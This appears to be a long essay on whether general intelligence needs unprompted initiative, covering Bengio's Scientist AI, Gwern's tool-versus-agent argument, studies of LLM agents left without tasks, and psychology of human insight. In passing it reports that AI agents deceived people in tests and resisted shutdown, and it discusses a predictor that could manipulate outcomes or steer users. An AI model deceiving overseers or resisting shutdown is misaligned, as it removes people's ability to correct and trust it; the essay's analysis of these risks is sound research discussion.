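The authors make two further points about autonomy, which Conner also reports. The first is that we shouldn't assume intelligence and autonomy belong together just because humans have both. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that one can exist without the other. The second is that autonomy matters for moral responsibility and isn't part of intelligence. That may explain why people care so much about autonomy, and Johnson reports that the authors consider responsible design more urgent as systems become more autonomous. But autonomy could matter for both responsibility and intelligence. Memory, for example, affects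 whether we can hold people responsible for breaking a promise, and that doesn't make it irrelevant to intelligence.

Conner adds that the authors have answered a slightly different claim from the one their critics make. The critics need only say that general intelligence requires autonomy, not that autonomy is part of it, just as tomatoes need sunlight to grow even though sunlight isn't part of a tomato.

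Chai and Railton defend such a claim about how intelligence develops, applying their point about learning through action to evolution. Even very simple organisms had to work out how to survive and reproduce, and acting gave them a way to learn. More flexible agents evolved from there, so in their account intelligence and agency had to develop together. They also treat agency as a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent.

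But having an ability may not require everything that acquiring it did. When critics complain that language models need far more examples than children do, Chen and colleagues similarly reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a year. If the history of an ability doesn't matter in that case, it is hard to see why an oracle should need to have had initiative in the past, let alone now. This reply to Chai and Railton works only if someone can build such an oracle, and their argument does give reason to doubt that.

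### Questions inside an answer

Recall may be enough to answer an easy question, but answering a hard one usually requires the solver to think of other questions, so the idea of a purely passive oracle is less clear than it looks.

Suppose someone asks which whole numbers are the difference of two square numbers. A sensible first move is to try small cases:

- 1 = 1 − 0, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 9 − 4, 7 = 16 − 9 and 8 = 9 − 1 all work.
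- 2 and 6 don't, and further trials rule out 10 and 14.

The missing numbers are four apart, which raises a new question about why numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 are always missing. The answer comes from writing a² − b² as (a − b)(a + b). These factors differ by the even number 2b, so they are either both odd or both even. Their product is odd if both are odd and a multiple of 4 if both are even, so it never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. A short check shows that every other number can be written as a difference of two squares.

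The person who asked didn't mention remainders or the number 4, so the solver had to come up with the question about them, and that was most of the work.

Reasoning models do this in text. Training rewards them for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, and they learn to write out long stretches of working before they reply. A commenter on Leiter Reports who works on these systems says they set themselves subgoals, keep track of them, and return to an earlier one after a dead end. The commenter warns that the written working may not accurately record the underlying computation. But the model reads its own text as input, so writing down a sub-question can change what it writes next.

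This meets the demand for problem finding, at least on a small scale. It is also unprompted in the own-output sense. But it isn't full initiation, because the chain began with a request, and the usefulness of each sub-question depends on that request. Someone who had just solved the problem about squares might start to wonder about cubes and forget the original question for a week. Rewarding a model for correct answers does little to encourage that detour.

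A machine that only answers can still choose many of the questions it works on. If it is good enough at hard problems to count as a general intelligence, it almost certainly does. The sufficiency claim and the insight requirement therefore differ much less than the comparison with Delphi suggests. They differ only on where the first question comes from and whether the system ever pursues a question that doesn't serve somebody's request.

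### A machine designed only to answer

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build something close to the oracle for safety reasons. AI agents have deceived people in tests, and some have resisted shutdown when they had an unfinished task. In 2025 he proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. His organisation LawZero is now working on it.

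The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a model that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. In symbols, the output is Q(y | x), an estimate of how probable claim y is in context x, given the training data.

Two features of the training are supposed to prevent the Predictor from picking up goals. First, before training, software labels most text as a record of what somebody said, so "the Earth is flat" becomes evidence about the person who wrote it rather than a fact for the Predictor to repeat. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to make its own predictions come true. LawZero illustrates this danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to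 predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The footballer can ensure an accurate prediction by forecasting defeat and then playing badly.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To steer people towards a harmful outcome, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Among Predictors with a given level of accuracy, the probability that training produces one that does this is at most about exp(K − dΨ). Here d is the enormous number of independent ways equally accurate Predictors can differ, and Ψ measures how rare the required coordination is. K covers everything that could make dangerous Predictors more common, such as an unlucky starting point or accidental correlations during training. If K stays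 small compared with dΨ, the probability is tiny.

This result would mean that an oracle could become very good at answering without acquiring aims of its own. But it depends on its assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that Ψ could collapse if training hardly penalises the harmful errors. They also don't yet have a complete method for labelling the data. So far the Predictor is a design with a proof, and no working version rivals today's models.

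The designers don't think a Predictor is enough by itself. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts: affordances, which are the actions available to a system; goal-directedness; and intelligence. They want as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two. But they admit that a component that only estimates probabilities can't generate hypotheses or "come up with insightful questions". So they add a generator to propose ideas and lines of reasoning, which the estimator then judges. A mathematician can use a stranger's proof after checking every line, and for the same reason the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy.

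In the July paper, a similar component is called the Explainer. For example, when the Predictor judges a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch, and the Predictor can be more confident about the conjecture if the sketch looks sound. The final probability is an average over several such suggestions.

People designing a pure answerer have therefore included a component that looks for useful questions. No experiment has shown that this is necessary, and someone may yet design one without it, but it fits the example of the squares. The component works only on the query it is given, so the whole system could do a great deal of problem finding and still never start anything unprompted.

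*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't understand the world without acting on it, because correlations don't settle what causes what. If people who take a certain vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may be helping them, healthy people may be more likely to buy vitamins, or wealth may explain both. A researcher can find out whether the vitamin helps by giving it to a random half of a group, but someone who only observes has to rely on assumptions about the causes.

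The point about causes is correct, but someone else can run the experiments. A machine that reads the results of the vitamin trial learns from them, just as most doctors do. If nobody has run the right experiment, an honest answerer can only report that it is unsure, or suggest an experiment if asked for one. Bengio and colleagues accept that a competitive system would have to gather information and ask targeted questions, but they would leave that to people, or to ordinary code that surrounds the Predictor and that humans can inspect. The Predictor could use tools, but only to improve its answer to the current query.

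### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky hoped that advanced AI would be a tool like Google Maps. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool only displays its calculation, while the agent carries out the action. In response, Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents.

Part of Gwern's case is economic. People who ask for directions usually want to reach a destination, and would be happier if they didn't have to drive there. Human supervision is also slow. If a person's checks take up half the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As machines improve, those checks account for more of the delay and catch fewer mistakes, so the pressure to remove the person grows.

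Gwern's other claim, about intelligence, is that a system answers better if it can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and when to stop. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial does. Even a little choice can help a lot. If n customers each join one of n queues at random, the longest delay grows roughly in proportion to log n / log log n. If each customer instead joins the shorter of two random queues, it grows only in proportion to log log n, and looking at three or more queues helps comparatively little beyond that.

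Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer, so it can match a tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act.

Even if all of that is right, it doesn't refute the sufficiency claim. The proof compares the best agent with the best tool, but general intelligence is a threshold, and the second-best system can still be above it. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine. An answerer can make choices like that between receiving a question and replying. Like the example of the squares, these choices suggest that good answers require a lot of internal choice, but they don't show that a system must start work unasked.

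A defender of tools can add that a language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text and is trained to act later, at a smaller scale. On that view, the agent is a thin layer over something much more like a tool. The thickness of that layer is an empirical question, and it may change as developers do more training through trial and error.

Bengio has moved some way towards Gwern on the economics. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the world is demanding agents and that he had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic side of his proposal. He now sees the Predictor's first use as a guardrail for other companies' agents. *AI Safety (2026)*, a paper from September, describes the same role. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences before the patch was installed.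 After that, Bengio wants to turn the Predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the system would estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and use the estimates to decide what to do.

Whether he gets the chance may depend on funding. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, and a full-scale version would cost billions.

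The user still sets the goal in Bengio's agent, however, and in nearly all of Gwern's examples, such as finding a photograph, making money on the stock market or getting across town. Customers who want those things have a reason to prefer a machine that needs little supervision, but not one that decides to work on something else. The commenter on Leiter Reports who described the reasoning models says companies avoid building systems that develop unpredictable goals because such systems would be a safety risk. The commenter sees this limit as a product choice, not a fundamental barrier, because researchers have experimented with "autotelic" agents, which generate their own goals.

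## What AI systems do when given no task

Companies train language models to carry out requests. Since 2025, several research groups have studied what the models do without one, by giving them tools and time but no task. Some of the models did almost nothing useful. Others started research projects, wrote philosophy about themselves or invented games.

### Eighteen runs in a loop

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with three runs of ten cycles for each model. A cycle worked like this:

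- The software sends the model a standing instruction, which includes the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."
- The model thinks and uses its tools. It can save and search notes in a memory that lasts for the whole run, and it can send messages to a human operator.
- It finishes with a reflection and a plan, written as a private note to itself.
- The software immediately starts the next cycle, with that note as input.

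The operator answered the model's messages but couldn't start a conversation. The model had no other tools, so it could write a program but not run it.

All 18 runs stayed active, and Szeider sorted them into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project over several cycles | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Running experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
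| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one of the self-experiments, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself, and afterwards it tried to predict only the type of action it would take. One Opus run started with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced, and moved on to theories of consciousness. The operator influenced that run. Opus dropped a loose analogy with Gödel's theorems after the operator challenged it, and its closing thoughts about finite time followed the operator's remark about being mortal.

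GPT-5 and o3 carried out projects in all six of their runs, and Opus philosophised in all three of its. Since every model received the same instruction, Szeider attributes the difference to training. That is plausible, but Szeider set the randomness in token choice close to zero, which tends to make a model's runs resemble each other. The agreement between runs of the same model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

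### The negative pheromone

One of the o3 runs came closest to an unprompted insight. The model chose to build up a store of knowledge about ant colonies. Ants inspired ant colony optimisation, a method for finding short routes. Simulated ants wander through a network and leave a chemical trail, or pheromone, which is stronger on good routes. Later ants tend to follow the stronger trails, and the pheromone slowly evaporates so that early mistakes fade.

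While considering how such algorithms fail, o3 proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It divided a route's attractiveness by 1 + τ^γ, where τ is the amount of negative pheromone on the route and γ controls how strongly it repels. With no negative pheromone, the divisor is 1 and the attractiveness stays the same. If τ is 3 and γ is 2, the divisor is 10, so the route becomes a tenth as attractive.

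In later cycles, o3 analysed a toy network with two routes and worked out when the algorithm would stabilise. It connected the idea to reward shaping, a way of guiding a learning program with extra rewards and penalties, and suggested that negative pheromone could steer such a program away from dangerous actions. It then wrote a test program that it couldn't run, so it traced through the code by reasoning and found four bugs.

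Nobody had mentioned ants, so o3 chose the question itself. But the idea of a negative pheromone was old, although Szeider describes the algorithm as novel. Real Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches with a repellent (*Distributed Pharaoh System for Network Routing*, 2012). Montgomery and Randall tried several versions in software in *Anti-pheromone as a tool for better exploration of search space* (2002). In *Problem Solving and Complex Systems* (2008), positive and negative deposits on the same route can add up to less than zero, which is close to what o3 called "signed" pheromone. Ramos, Rodrigues and Louçã added a negative pheromone to a standard ant algorithm in *Second Order Swarm Intelligence* and tested it on travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest tour of a set of cities.

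Sources disagree on how well the idea works. *A Model for Foraging Ants, Controlled by Spiking Neural Networks* (2015) says it improves results on such problems by narrowing the search. The abstract of an IIIA-CSIC talk, *Adding Negative Learning to Ant Colony Optimization*, says decades of attempts have "mostly" had "limited success" and proposes a different mechanism.

So others had already had the idea of a negative pheromone. It may not have been new to o3 either, because its training data probably included some of this work. o3 labelled it a "new idea", but a model can't search its training data to check. The connection with reward shaping might be more original, but o3 never got to test whether it was useful.

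### Ten models and a folder of work

Szeider's agents had little to work on except their own notes. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models realistic office files. The four scenarios were a city budget that residents help to decide, a hospital's staffing plan, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of local waterways. Each folder contained records, procedures, deadlines and unresolved problems, such as an overdue review or a gap in the data. The researchers could check any solution against the records.

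Only the model changed the files, and no colleague ever sent a message, so whatever happened could be attributed to the model and its instruction. The model took one action per turn, such as reading a file, writing one or ending the run, for up to 50 turns.

Three of the instructions were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task." A fourth was to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Repeating every combination 15 times gave 2,400 runs, 1,800 of them open-ended.

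In the open-ended runs, the models read the records 96.9% of the time, but only 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. When the instruction asked for a summary, 86.0% of runs produced something, though only half of them read the records they were summarising. The researchers also classified every run by the files it left behind. The open-ended runs came out as follows:

| Outcome | Share | What happened |
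|---|---|---|
| Idle | 80.3% | Wrote no file and continued to the turn or time limit |
| Stopped after reading | 2.7% | Read at least five record files, wrote nothing and ended the run |
| Boilerplate | 6.3% | Wrote only very short or generic files |
| Grounded | 9.3% | Wrote something specific, with no errors when checked against the records |
| Contradicting | 1.4% | Made at least one claim that the records contradict |

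The label "idle" is slightly misleading, because these models were still active. Over all 2,400 runs, they spent 27.3% of their turns rereading files. In one run, Mistral Small opened the introductory file at turn 1 and was still rereading it at turn 50. A model that spent all 50 turns reflecting on its own nature without saving a file would also count as idle, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Szeider's patterns.

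The inactivity might have had a simple explanation if the models had lacked material, but an earlier study by Kozachek counts against that. It put the same ten models in a nearly empty sandbox, a sealed-off workspace, for 1,000 runs. Kozachek and Srivastava reanalysed those runs with the same 50-turn limit and found that 16.0% of the open-ended ones had produced something. The difference from 18.7% could easily be chance. The averages conceal large differences between models, however:

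| Model | Produced something in the empty sandbox | Produced something with office files |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | not comparable | 0.0% |

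(Over half of Gemma's turns in the empty sandbox were commands the software couldn't read.)

The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen rose by about 20 percentage points when they had something to work on. Apertus and Llama produced less, so the average barely changed.

A high rate of production does not indicate useful initiative. Apertus wrote only boilerplate in more than half of its open-ended runs. A typical Llama run spent 36 turns listing folders, created four empty folders and wrote three similar files with little content. Claude Sonnet 4's production rate of 32.2% understates its performance, because the measure uses only the main label of each turn and misses some files. About half of its runs left a file with specific content. Everything checkable was right in 37.2% of its runs, and something was wrong in 13.3%.

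### Newer models

Four of these ten models are small, with 12 billion weights or fewer, and the others include cheap or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. Kozachek and Srivastava had a limited budget and spent only about $120 on all 2,400 runs. So the 80.3% is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

A follow-up used a fifth instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," and included one stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the unresolved problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% of runs for the other nine models. But in 35% of its runs, it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

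In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, though these also predate GPT-6 Astra. They left each agent for 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the software reset the island and the model's context, but the agent kept its notes. Thirteen of the agents used Claude Opus 4.7. They built towers, climbed hills, laid out constellations and bowled with the rock, and one spelled its own name in cubes.

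Some of the agents also ran experiments. After noticing that a block thrown during a jump went unusually high, one agent proposed that a thrown object inherits the thrower's velocity. It reasoned that a throw on the way down should then fall short, tried it, and was right. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. An AI coding tool had added the rule while writing the simulator. When the researchers deleted all mention of the trick from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest hill, up from one minute.

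This is better evidence of unrequested discovery than the negative pheromone, because the agents couldn't have read about this particular island. But the discovery is very modest. The agents found that a principle familiar to anyone who has thrown a ball from a moving bicycle also held in one small artificial world.

Other recent models did much less. Of five agents using GPT-5.5, only one recorded building a tower, and the group spent more time resting or tidying files. Five agents using Kimi K2.6 also did a narrow range of things. These agents ran in different harnesses from the Claude ones, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models. Even Opus needed the hourly resets to stay active, since without them agents often fell into idle loops after a few hours.

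Agents outside such experiments haven't shown much more initiative. The six long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) mostly reacted to people at first and later increasingly to one another, but they continued to start little activity themselves. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that begins choosing its own jobs once the user has been away for half an hour. However, the software running the agent notifies it of the absence, and the agent follows built-in routines, so most of the initiative comes from that software.

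### What the instruction contributes

"Do what you want" is itself a prompt. Like Headlong's instruction, it may explain why a model acts at all, but not why o3 chose ants. The experiments differ a lot in how strongly their instructions direct the model.

Szeider's instruction describes the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and requires it to proactively choose what to explore, so a model that starts a project is following instructions. "You have no assigned task" contains no request, so leaving the files alone is consistent with it. The wording may therefore explain as much of the difference between Szeider's 18 active runs and the 80.3% of runs that were idle in the office scenarios as the models do.

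The island agents also received encouragement. A file described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever one stopped, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without the description and with a much shorter instruction, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. That was a useful check, but other hints remained. The otherwise blank notes file still had instructions to label unverified hypotheses and write down what would confirm or refute them, which is a fairly strong suggestion to experiment.

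Kozachek and Srivastava tried four rewordings of their instructions on two models. Llama produced work in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and scenario. In the college scenario, the share of runs in which Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction was 60% under the original wording, 0% under one paraphrase and 100% under another. The quality of the work was more stable. Llama never wrote anything specific enough to check, and the files Qwen wrote agreed with the records. An exact percentage from this kind of experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model, though the kind of work the model produces may be better evidence.

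### Is the idleness a product of training?

The models in the idle runs may have done nothing because training taught them to wait for instructions. Developers reward models for doing what users ask, and a good assistant doesn't rewrite a hospital's staffing plan without being asked. If so, the models might be able to find and solve problems unprompted, but training has discouraged them from doing so.

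Several of the office results fit this. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in the empty sandbox. It had no way to ask for one, so the researchers recorded these runs as inaction. When told to see what needed doing, GPT-4.1 mini named at least one of the unresolved problems in 87% of runs but worked on none of them. Buyers may also reward such restraint. The researchers' university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive, because the model wrote no boilerplate and nothing that contradicted the records.

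There is also direct evidence that training can reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models in three text-based worlds without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions the models discovered in up to 100 steps. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after further training that rewarded only completed tasks. The same training cut Qwen2.5-7B's average from 22.2% to 12.6%, and in a simulated science laboratory that model stopped after about seven steps instead of 63.

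When the researchers rewarded exploration as well as completed tasks, the model explored more efficiently than one trained on tasks alone. It was also better at the tasks, with a success rate of 77.2% for Qwen3-4B, against 73.9% with task rewards only.

These results show that the choice of rewards matters, but they don't establish that ordinary instruction training causes idleness. Ye and colleagues told their models to explore, so they measured how well a model explores on request. Extensive training doesn't always have this effect either. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that companies use for many tasks, found 89.5%.

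Other evidence points to a missing ability. When asked for a summary, the models produced something in 86.0% of runs, so they could write files, but writing a summary is much easier than deciding which problem in a folder deserves attention. The repeated rereading doesn't look much like restraint either, since a model waiting for an instruction could have ended the run. In 51.7% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote no file and said neither that it needed an instruction nor that the files should stay as they were.

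Researchers could separate the two explanations fairly easily by giving the same models a new instruction: "Find the most important unresolved problem in these files and fix it." This permits action without revealing what the problem is. The earlier instruction to "see what needs doing" came close, but taken literally, it requires only looking. If the idle models now fixed the right problems, they already had the ability, and restraint had kept them from using it. If they wrote boilerplate or fixed something trivial, restraint can't be the whole explanation.

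To find out whether training caused the restraint, researchers would have to control the training. They could take one model that has only learned to predict text and make three copies:

- **Tools only.** This copy learns how to issue commands and use files, because otherwise it could hardly take part.
- **Requests.** This copy learns the same commands and then gets rewards for carrying out requests.
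- **Requests and initiative.** This copy gets the same amount of training, but some of the rewards are for useful work that nobody requested, in the hospital and college scenarios only.

All three copies would then go into the waterways scenario with no task. If the tools-only copy did useful work there and the requests copy didn't, training on requests would be the likely cause of the idleness. If only the copy with initiative training did useful work, and a small amount of that training was enough, the model probably already had the ability but needed training to use it. If that copy improved in hospitals and colleges but still did nothing useful with the waterways, it had learned habits for those two settings but still lacked the general ability to find work worth doing.

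The answer may differ between models. GPT-4.1 mini seems to have shown restraint, since it kept naming problems without acting on them. In 60 runs under the same instruction, Llama 3.1 8B never named a problem or wrote that it needed to be told what to do. In 88% of those runs, it wrote no file and continued until it hit the limit.

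## How unprompted human insight is

Those who say general intelligence requires unprompted insight use humans as the standard and assume that humans regularly have original ideas nobody asked for. The usual example is an idea that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had in 1880 while boarding an omnibus.

### Poincaré and the omnibus

In *Science and Method* (1908), Poincaré described spending two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. Every day he sat at his desk for an hour or two, tried many combinations and got nowhere. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had established that some of these functions did exist. He called them Fuchsian functions. He then set out to write them as a quotient of two series, using the better-known elliptic functions as his guide, and succeeded.

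Poincaré left his home in Caen for a geology excursion and forgot about mathematics. In Coutances, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define his functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of it, went on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

An elliptic function repeats when its input shifts by certain amounts, so that f(z + p) = f(z), much as a wallpaper pattern repeats across a wall. A Fuchsian function repeats when its input changes from z to (az + b)/(cz + d), for certain sets of numbers a, b, c and d. Poincaré's idea was roughly that each such change, like sliding or turning a tile, is a rigid movement in hyperbolic geometry, where a line can have many parallels through the same point. He could therefore treat his functions as patterns on a hyperbolic surface, just as elliptic functions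 are patterns on a flat one. *Poincaré and complex function theory* (Gray, 2010) describes this as the first use of non-Euclidean geometry outside pure geometry.

Nobody had asked Poincaré for that connection, but according to Gray, the work began with a prize competition of the Paris Academy of Sciences. The Academy wanted an important improvement to the theory of linear differential equations. Gray says the competition also aimed to push French mathematicians towards the kind of work their German colleagues were doing. The Academy set the subject in March 1879, with a deadline of 1 June 1880, and Poincaré sent three supplements to his entry later that year (*Autour de pratiques algébriques de Poincaré*, 2012). The first, dated 28 June, already stressed the link with hyperbolic geometry (*Henri Poincaré and his "model" of hyperbolic geometry*, 2016).

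The Academy named a field and let entrants choose the question. Poincaré opens the supplement, reprinted in *Trois suppléments sur les fonctions fuchsiennes* (1997), by asking whether a theorem by the German mathematician Lazarus Fuchs always holds in a particular case, and what follows if it does. He chose that question in response to a paper Fuchs had just published. So the omnibus idea followed a good deal of prompting. It still counts as unrequested if that means only that nobody requested that particular insight or named its topic, because the Academy hadn't mentioned geometry.

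Poincaré described two more ideas of this kind. One came to him on a cliff walk, after he had given up in disgust on some problems in arithmetic, and it connected those problems with non-Euclidean geometry too. The other came to him in the street during his military service and solved a difficulty that had held up his work on Fuchsian functions.

The idea that came to Poincaré in the street was an unplanned answer, since he already had the problem and only the timing of the solution was unexpected. An unasked question is a problem that someone takes up although nobody has raised it. The two are easy to confuse because both can feel as if they came from nowhere. An unasked question can satisfy the insight requirement, even if it occurs to someone working at a desk, but an unplanned answer to somebody else's question cannot.

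Poincaré himself believed that such inspirations came only after days of deliberate and apparently useless effort. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. In his account, conscious work unhooks some of them, and they keep moving and colliding after the thinker turns to other things. Because the thinker chose those atoms for their relevance to the problem, their collisions are more likely than random ones to produce something useful.

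### Incubation

Psychologists use the term "incubation" for a break from an unsolved problem that makes a solution more likely. In a typical experiment, researchers interrupt people working on a problem and later let them try again, while a control group works without the break.

*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by Silveira on the cheap necklace problem. The solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed necklace. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3 cents, and the budget is 15 cents. Most people try to join the chains end to end, which costs 20 cents because they have to open and close four links. The solution is to take one chain apart completely, for 6 cents, and use its three links to join the other three chains, for 9 cents. Silveira interrupted people after they got stuck. Some resumed work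 after a short questionnaire, while others took a four-hour break and then got the same sheet of paper back. Those who took a break were more likely to solve the problem.

In 2009, Sio and Ormerod published a meta-analysis of 117 studies of incubation, which means taking a break from a problem. Gilhooly's summary in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* gives the average benefit as 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't. The benefit was larger when people did something easy during the break than when they did something demanding or nothing at all.

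*Inspired by distraction* (2012) tested whether a break helps people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. People who spent the break on an easy task, chosen because it lets the mind wander, improved more than people who did a demanding task, rested or had no break. They improved on problems they had already worked on before the break.

Poincaré may have overestimated how much deliberate work must come first. Gilhooly also reports a meta-analysis of 92 studies of decisions in which the break came immediately, before people had worked on the problem. The break still helped slightly (g = 0.224, on nearly the same scale). But in those studies too, the researchers had told people what the problem was.

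Psychologists disagree about why breaks help. The mind may keep working on the problem unconsciously, people may return to it consciously for a few moments at a time, or they may forget the wrong approach they were stuck on. Gilhooly favours unconscious work, and Yuan and Shen (2016), in a commentary on Gilhooly's paper, agree that it matters when a problem has many possible answers. The review *Creativity* is more cautious, because the factors known to change how much breaks help don't show whether any unconscious work takes place.

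None of these explanations makes the solution unprompted. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* treats incubation as a hidden search directed at a goal. If that is right, the researcher's problem still guides the person's thoughts during the break. If people instead merely forget a bad approach, they may do no relevant thinking during the break, and the new idea comes when they see the problem again.

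### Mind wandering at work

Some studies of mind wandering look at people who chose more of their own problems. Definitions vary, but *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) defines mind wandering as thoughts that are unrelated to the current task and depart spontaneously from what the person was thinking about before.

Neuroscientists associate such thoughts with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is more active when people rest or let their minds wander than when they concentrate on an outside task. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues, 2021) describes a common theory in which this network helps generate creative ideas while the networks for cognitive control evaluate them. But activity in the network doesn't show where a thought's topic came from. Someone who rests after an hour on a hard problem may well still be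 thinking about it.

In two studies, Gable and colleagues surveyed professional writers and theoretical physicists every night about their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. The first study followed 45 physicists and 53 writers for two weeks, and the second followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week. The participants rated their ideas again three or six months later.

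The researchers counted an idea as coming from mind wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. By that strict definition, mind wandering produced 19.9% of the ideas in the first study and 19.2% in the second. People rated these ideas about as creative and important as their others, both on the day and months later. Mind wandering produced a larger share of the ideas on problems where people were stuck than on those where work was going steadily. The shares were 26.2% and 13.9% in the first study, and 19.7% and 9.2% in the second.

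The findings so far concern unplanned answers, but the survey also asked about the state of the problem. For 22.9% of ideas in the first study and 27.7% in the second, people replied that it was a new problem they hadn't been working on. This is some of the best available evidence that people have insights on problems they hadn't taken up before.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often ideas on new problems came during mind wandering. In the first study, 19.9% of all ideas came during mind wandering, but the share was lower for ideas on existing problems as a whole, so it must have been about a third for ideas on new problems. The same calculation for the second study gives 38%. Ideas on new problems that came while the person was neither working nor thinking about anything related therefore account for roughly 7% of all ideas in the first study and 11% in the second.

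Even these ideas may have been prompted. The survey didn't record who had raised the problem. A physicist might have heard it from a colleague, and a screenwriter might have heard it from a producer. The participants also knew they would get an email every evening asking for a creative idea. The request was general and optional, but it may have made them look for ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. A future diary study could resolve the larger of these two doubts by adding a question about whether someone else had raised the problem first.

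### Sleep and hidden rules

In other experiments, researchers give people a task without telling them there is a much quicker way to do it. Discovering the shortcut differs from answering a question because nobody has asked whether there is one.

The best-known task of this kind is the number reduction task. The version that Lacaux and colleagues used starts with eight digits, each of them 1, 4 or 9. The person combines the first two digits into a result, combines that result with the third digit, and continues to the end. Two equal digits give the same digit again, and two different digits give the one that is missing. The string 1 4 1 9 4 9 4 9 works like this:

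- 1 and 4 give 9
- 9 and 1 give 4
- 4 and 9 give 1
- 1 and 4 give 9
- 9 and 9 give 9
- 9 and 4 give 1
- 1 and 9 give 4, which is the answer

The second result was also 4, because the researchers had designed every string so that the second result matched the final one. Anyone who noticed this could stop after two steps.

Wagner and colleagues (2004) tested whether sleep helps people notice such a rule. A later review by members of the same team, *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), reports that a night of sleep tripled the number of people who found the rule, from a base rate of about 20%.

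Lacaux and colleagues tested whether a few moments of very light sleep would be enough to help people find the rule. They gave 103 people 60 strings to solve and excluded the 16 who found the rule while solving these. The rest relaxed for 20 minutes in a dark room, holding a bottle that would fall and wake them if they dozed off. Electrodes recorded who stayed awake, who only reached N1, the lightest stage of sleep, and who reached the deeper stage N2. The remaining participants then solved another 270 strings.

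Of those who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the rule, compared with 31% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached N2, a deeper stage. No one woke up knowing the rule, and those who found it did so after 94 more strings on average. People who reported dream-like images during the break were no more likely to find it.

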